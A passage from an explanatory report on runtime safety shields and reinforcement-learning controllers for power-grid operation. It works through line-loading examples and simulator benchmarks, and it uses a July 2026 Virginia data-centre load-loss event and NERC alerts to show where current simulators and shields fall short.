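3. If the highest loading is within the limit, the grid carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the software substitutes a safer action or does nothing.

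Action correction, the method tested for data halls, can shrink a setpoint change until it is safe. Switching a transmission line can't be scaled down this way because the line is either connected or not, so a shield has to replace an unsafe switch with a different action.

Suppose a town draws 165 MW from a power station through two parallel lines. Line A can carry 100 MW and line B 200 MW. The lines' electrical properties determine how the power divides, and here line A takes two-thirds. The shield allows each line to carry up to 98% of its capacity.

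| Proposed action | Flow on A | Flow on B | Highest loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 110 MW | 55 MW | 110% | fails |
| Disconnect A | 0 MW | 165 MW | 83% | passes |
| Disconnect B | 165 MW | 0 MW | 165% | fails |
| Generate 20 MW in the town | 97 MW | 48 MW | 97% | passes |

Disconnecting the overloaded line solves the problem for free. With both lines connected, line A reaches its limit when the town draws 150 MW, even though the two lines together could carry 300 MW.

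The substitute action also matters. In this example, if the policy proposes disconnecting B and the software does nothing instead, A remains at 110%.

### A shield under forced line outages

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained policies with PPO on a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op and tested a safety shield. According to the paper's appendix, a policy could only do nothing or disconnect one line, and the shield replaced any action that would load a line above 98% with doing nothing. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy sets goals for the grid's layout and a lower layer carries them out. The appendix lists the same actions for every version, so it is unclear what the hierarchy adds.

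Each episode lasted up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Malik ran 30 episodes under normal conditions and 20 with a forced line outage, then ran the policies on a larger grid without retraining them. The table gives the average of each episode's highest line loading.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Plain policy | 164.3 | 92% | not reported |
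| Normal | Plain policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | not reported |
| Normal | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 96% | not reported |
| Line outage | Plain policy | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage | Plain policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200.0 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
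| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy only | 200.0 | 98% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shielded plain policy still reached an average peak of 114%, although Malik describes the shield as a hard guarantee that does not depend on the policy. The likely reason is the substitute action. Doing nothing after an outage can leave a line overloaded, and disconnecting a second line often makes things worse, so the shield may have no safe action to choose.

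The hierarchical policy with a shield survived all 20 outage episodes. The shield blocked only one action in every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy. Malik did not test the policy without the shield under outages, or report how long the grid would have lasted with no action. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, a similar grid lasted 847 steps on average with no controller, so surviving for 200 steps may take little skill. Twenty successes are also consistent with a collapse probability of up to 14% per episode.

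The results on the larger grid are even less informative about the shield, because every version survived and the plain policy's peak loading was within a percentage point of the full system's. They don't support Malik's conclusion that plain policies are too fragile for this work. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the larger grid and still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so someone should reproduce the results before an operator relies on them.

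### What a one-step check misses

As in a data hall, an action that passes a one-step check can still cause a violation later. Suppose the town in the example now draws 95 MW, and demand grows by 2 MW per step. The policy proposes disconnecting line B. Line A would carry 97 MW at the next step, which is 97% of its limit, so the action passes. Two steps later, A carries 101 MW and exceeds its 100 MW limit. Grid2Op makes controllers wait several steps before reconnecting a line, so B may not be available in time.

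The check in Malik's paper also leaves out disturbances, although the paper's model of the grid includes them. If lightning disconnects a line just after the simulation, the approved action may no longer be safe. Grid operators therefore normally require the system to survive the loss of any single line. In the first example, disconnecting A passes the shield but leaves the town dependent on B.

Stricter checks take more computation. The 14-substation grid has 203 distinct switching actions, counting doing nothing. Testing each one with all 20 lines in service, and again with each line missing, takes 203 × 21 = 4,263 simulations per decision. Looking three steps ahead without any line losses means checking 203³ sequences, or about 8.4 million. Tree search keeps this manageable by exploring only a few sequences, but it can miss the one needed. Malik proposes multi-step prediction as future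 work.

### The speed and cost of grid simulators

Simulating a grid now takes little computing time. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites standard grid calculations to run entirely on a graphics processor. In its transmission task, a controller for a grid with 118 connection points decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much each should produce. One workstation completed 20 million training steps, equivalent to over 1,100 years of operation, in less than nine minutes.

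The same task took about three hours when the simulation ran on an ordinary processor. The recorded times for both conventional versions are within a second of three hours, which suggests they hit a time limit, so the real speed advantage may be larger than the published factor of 21. Pan and colleagues also cite an earlier grid benchmark that needed about 120,000 processor hours to train and test its controllers.

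A grid simulator is easy to set up partly because the same equations apply to every grid. An operator mainly has to supply the layout, the electrical properties of the lines and their limits, most of which are already on file. Models of cooling plants and reactors need much more work for each site, and BCOOLER's developers had to work without an accurate model.

Fast simulation has not made the learned controllers safe. Pan and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that uses Lagrangian penalties, as the reactor's controller did:

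| | PPO | PPO with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Overload rate, normal conditions | 36% | 6% |
| Overload rate, line limits cut by 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Overload rate, demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

If the overload rate is the share of half-hour steps with an overload, a 6% rate means overloads in nearly three steps a day. The penalties more than doubled the operating cost and still left far too many overloads for a hard limit.

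Marchesini and colleagues developed RL2Grid with grid operators in France, Germany and Britain. Its 39 tasks are based on Grid2Op and use grids with up to 118 substations. They found that two simple rules, reconnecting lines and taking no action when no intervention is needed, greatly improved every learning algorithm they tried. They also acknowledge that limits that must hold at every moment describe a grid better than budgets on cumulative cost.

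The standard RL2Grid reward shows why separate limits are necessary. One part adds up the spare capacity on all lines, counting overloads as negative. In the two-line example with 165 MW of demand, doing nothing leaves A 10 MW over its limit and B 145 MW under, for a total of +135 MW. Disconnecting A leaves 35 MW spare on B, and the reward subtracts a penalty for the disconnected line. This part of the reward therefore favours the overload. The full reward also includes a term for survival, which may correct the preference if the overload eventually causes a collapse.

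### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates power flows once per five-minute step, as if the grid had settled. A 60 Hz grid goes through 18,000 cycles between steps, while protective relays can act within two or three. The simulator has simple rules for overloaded lines, but it does not reproduce each relay's settings or the brief swings in voltage and frequency that can trigger a relay.

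Real measurements also contain errors. If a sensor reads 3% low, a line that appears to be at 98% of its limit is really at 101%, and even a perfect simulation will start from the wrong state. Operators in neighbouring control rooms may also respond to the same problem at the same time, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Real grids may also allow less switching than the benchmarks assume. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often they can operate each switch without wearing it out. They think simulators must become more realistic before any controller runs a real grid. Pan and colleagues warn that good results in PowerZooJax do not guarantee safe operation, because it uses public or synthetic grid models and simplified constraints.

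### Data centres that disconnect within seconds

On 22 July 2026, part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of Dominion, the local utility, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects automatically and disconnects again |
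| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Each end of the line tries again and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switch to backup power |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The last attempts to reconnect fail |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW switch to backup power |

The relays worked as designed and cleared the fault each time within three cycles (a twentieth of a second). The data centres disconnected because their own protection systems reacted to abnormal voltage. The first wave of disconnections raised the grid's voltage, which caused the second. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its load and slightly less than the sum of the two waves. Operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, and PJM reports no significant harm to reliability. Two similar events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each removed about 1,500 MW of load.

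All of this could happen between two steps of Grid2Op. The simulator's demand data, which Marchesini and colleagues describe as representing ideal conditions, would not have prepared a learner for it either. Pan and colleagues' stress test raises demand by 15%, a very different problem from losing thousands of megawatts in one district.

A shield that checks only line loadings would also miss much of the danger. Losing the data centres' demand generally reduces flow on the lines that supply them, but voltage and frequency rise across the grid. Flows can also increase elsewhere, as when PJM's exports to neighbouring grids rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds.

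In RL2Grid, reconnecting a line is one of the expert rules that improve performance, but in Virginia the data centres disconnected from the grid during repeated attempts to reconnect a line that was still faulty. A controller trained in a simulator where faults never persist through reconnection could treat reconnecting a line as harmless.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, had already warned about these loads. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that planning studies had failed to predict many losses of data centre load since 2022. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert with seven "essential actions", its third ever at that level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and power oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving little or no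 time to respond.

The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks planners to collect much of the data that a grid simulator lacks. This includes how quickly each data centre's demand can rise and fall, which voltages make it disconnect, how its backup supply behaves and when it will reconnect. The alert also asks grid owners to install fast recorders and test new data centres before normal operation, including at voltages 10% above and below normal where possible. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions.

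According to PJM, the federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. These will not specify which voltage disturbances a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

Better data would remove some of the grid simulator's cost advantage, because each data centre needs its own model and a new one whenever its equipment or use changes. The simulator would also have to calculate voltage over fractions of a second to predict which data centres disconnect; adding sudden disconnections to Grid2Op's random events would not be enough.

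### When other operators also use AI

Grid controllers also have to cope with one another. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, model this as a game between power generators and aggregators, which manage demand for groups of consumers. Operators take turns at random to change how much they produce or consume. An operator chooses action a with probability proportional to

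exp(T·u(a)),

where u(a) is its payoff, including a penalty for any mismatch between total supply and demand. A higher T makes the best action more likely, but operators still sometimes choose a poor one. In the main experiment, operators with AI can choose any action, while the others consider only actions close to their present one.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each of several levels of adoption. With few AI users, the grid's total payoff rose steadily. With more AI users, it rose faster, but more runs later fell to a much worse outcome and tended to stay there. An AI user's occasional bad choice could be very large, and the next operators often could not compensate for it. When the researchers limited AI users to nearby actions, these declines disappeared, but the final payoff was lower than in the best unrestricted runs. Step limits on the proton accelerator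 similarly improved stability but reduced range.

The model is weak evidence about real grids. It has no limits on individual lines, and its AI users just have more options; they do not learn. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and they caution that other algorithms may behave differently.

But the underlying problem does not depend on that model, because each learner's environment includes the other controllers, and its transition probabilities change whenever they update their policies. Shields can fail for a related reason. In the two-line example with 95 MW of demand, one controller could propose disconnecting A while another proposes disconnecting B. Each action passes its own check because the remaining line can carry 95 MW, but if both go ahead, the town loses its supply. The controllers would need to share their plans or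 act one at a time, with a new simulation after each action.

### Learned controllers on live grids

There appears to be no public record of a learned controller switching lines on a live transmission grid by itself. Marchesini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still rearrange the grid manually. A member of the La Javaness team, one of the 2023 winners, says in *The Evolution of Grid Operations* that the company is turning its prototype into an assistant for human dispatchers. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a more limited use of AI, helping staff with requests to take equipment out of service.

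RAND reports in an article that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault may involve automatic action, but the article does not name a system or say whether a person approves each step. RAND recommends that companies test AI in supervised trials before using it on the grid and report any use to regulators.

Human approval protects the grid only if the operator has time to judge each suggestion. The Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves 67 seconds apart, and an assistant trained on data at five-minute intervals would have offered little useful advice between them.
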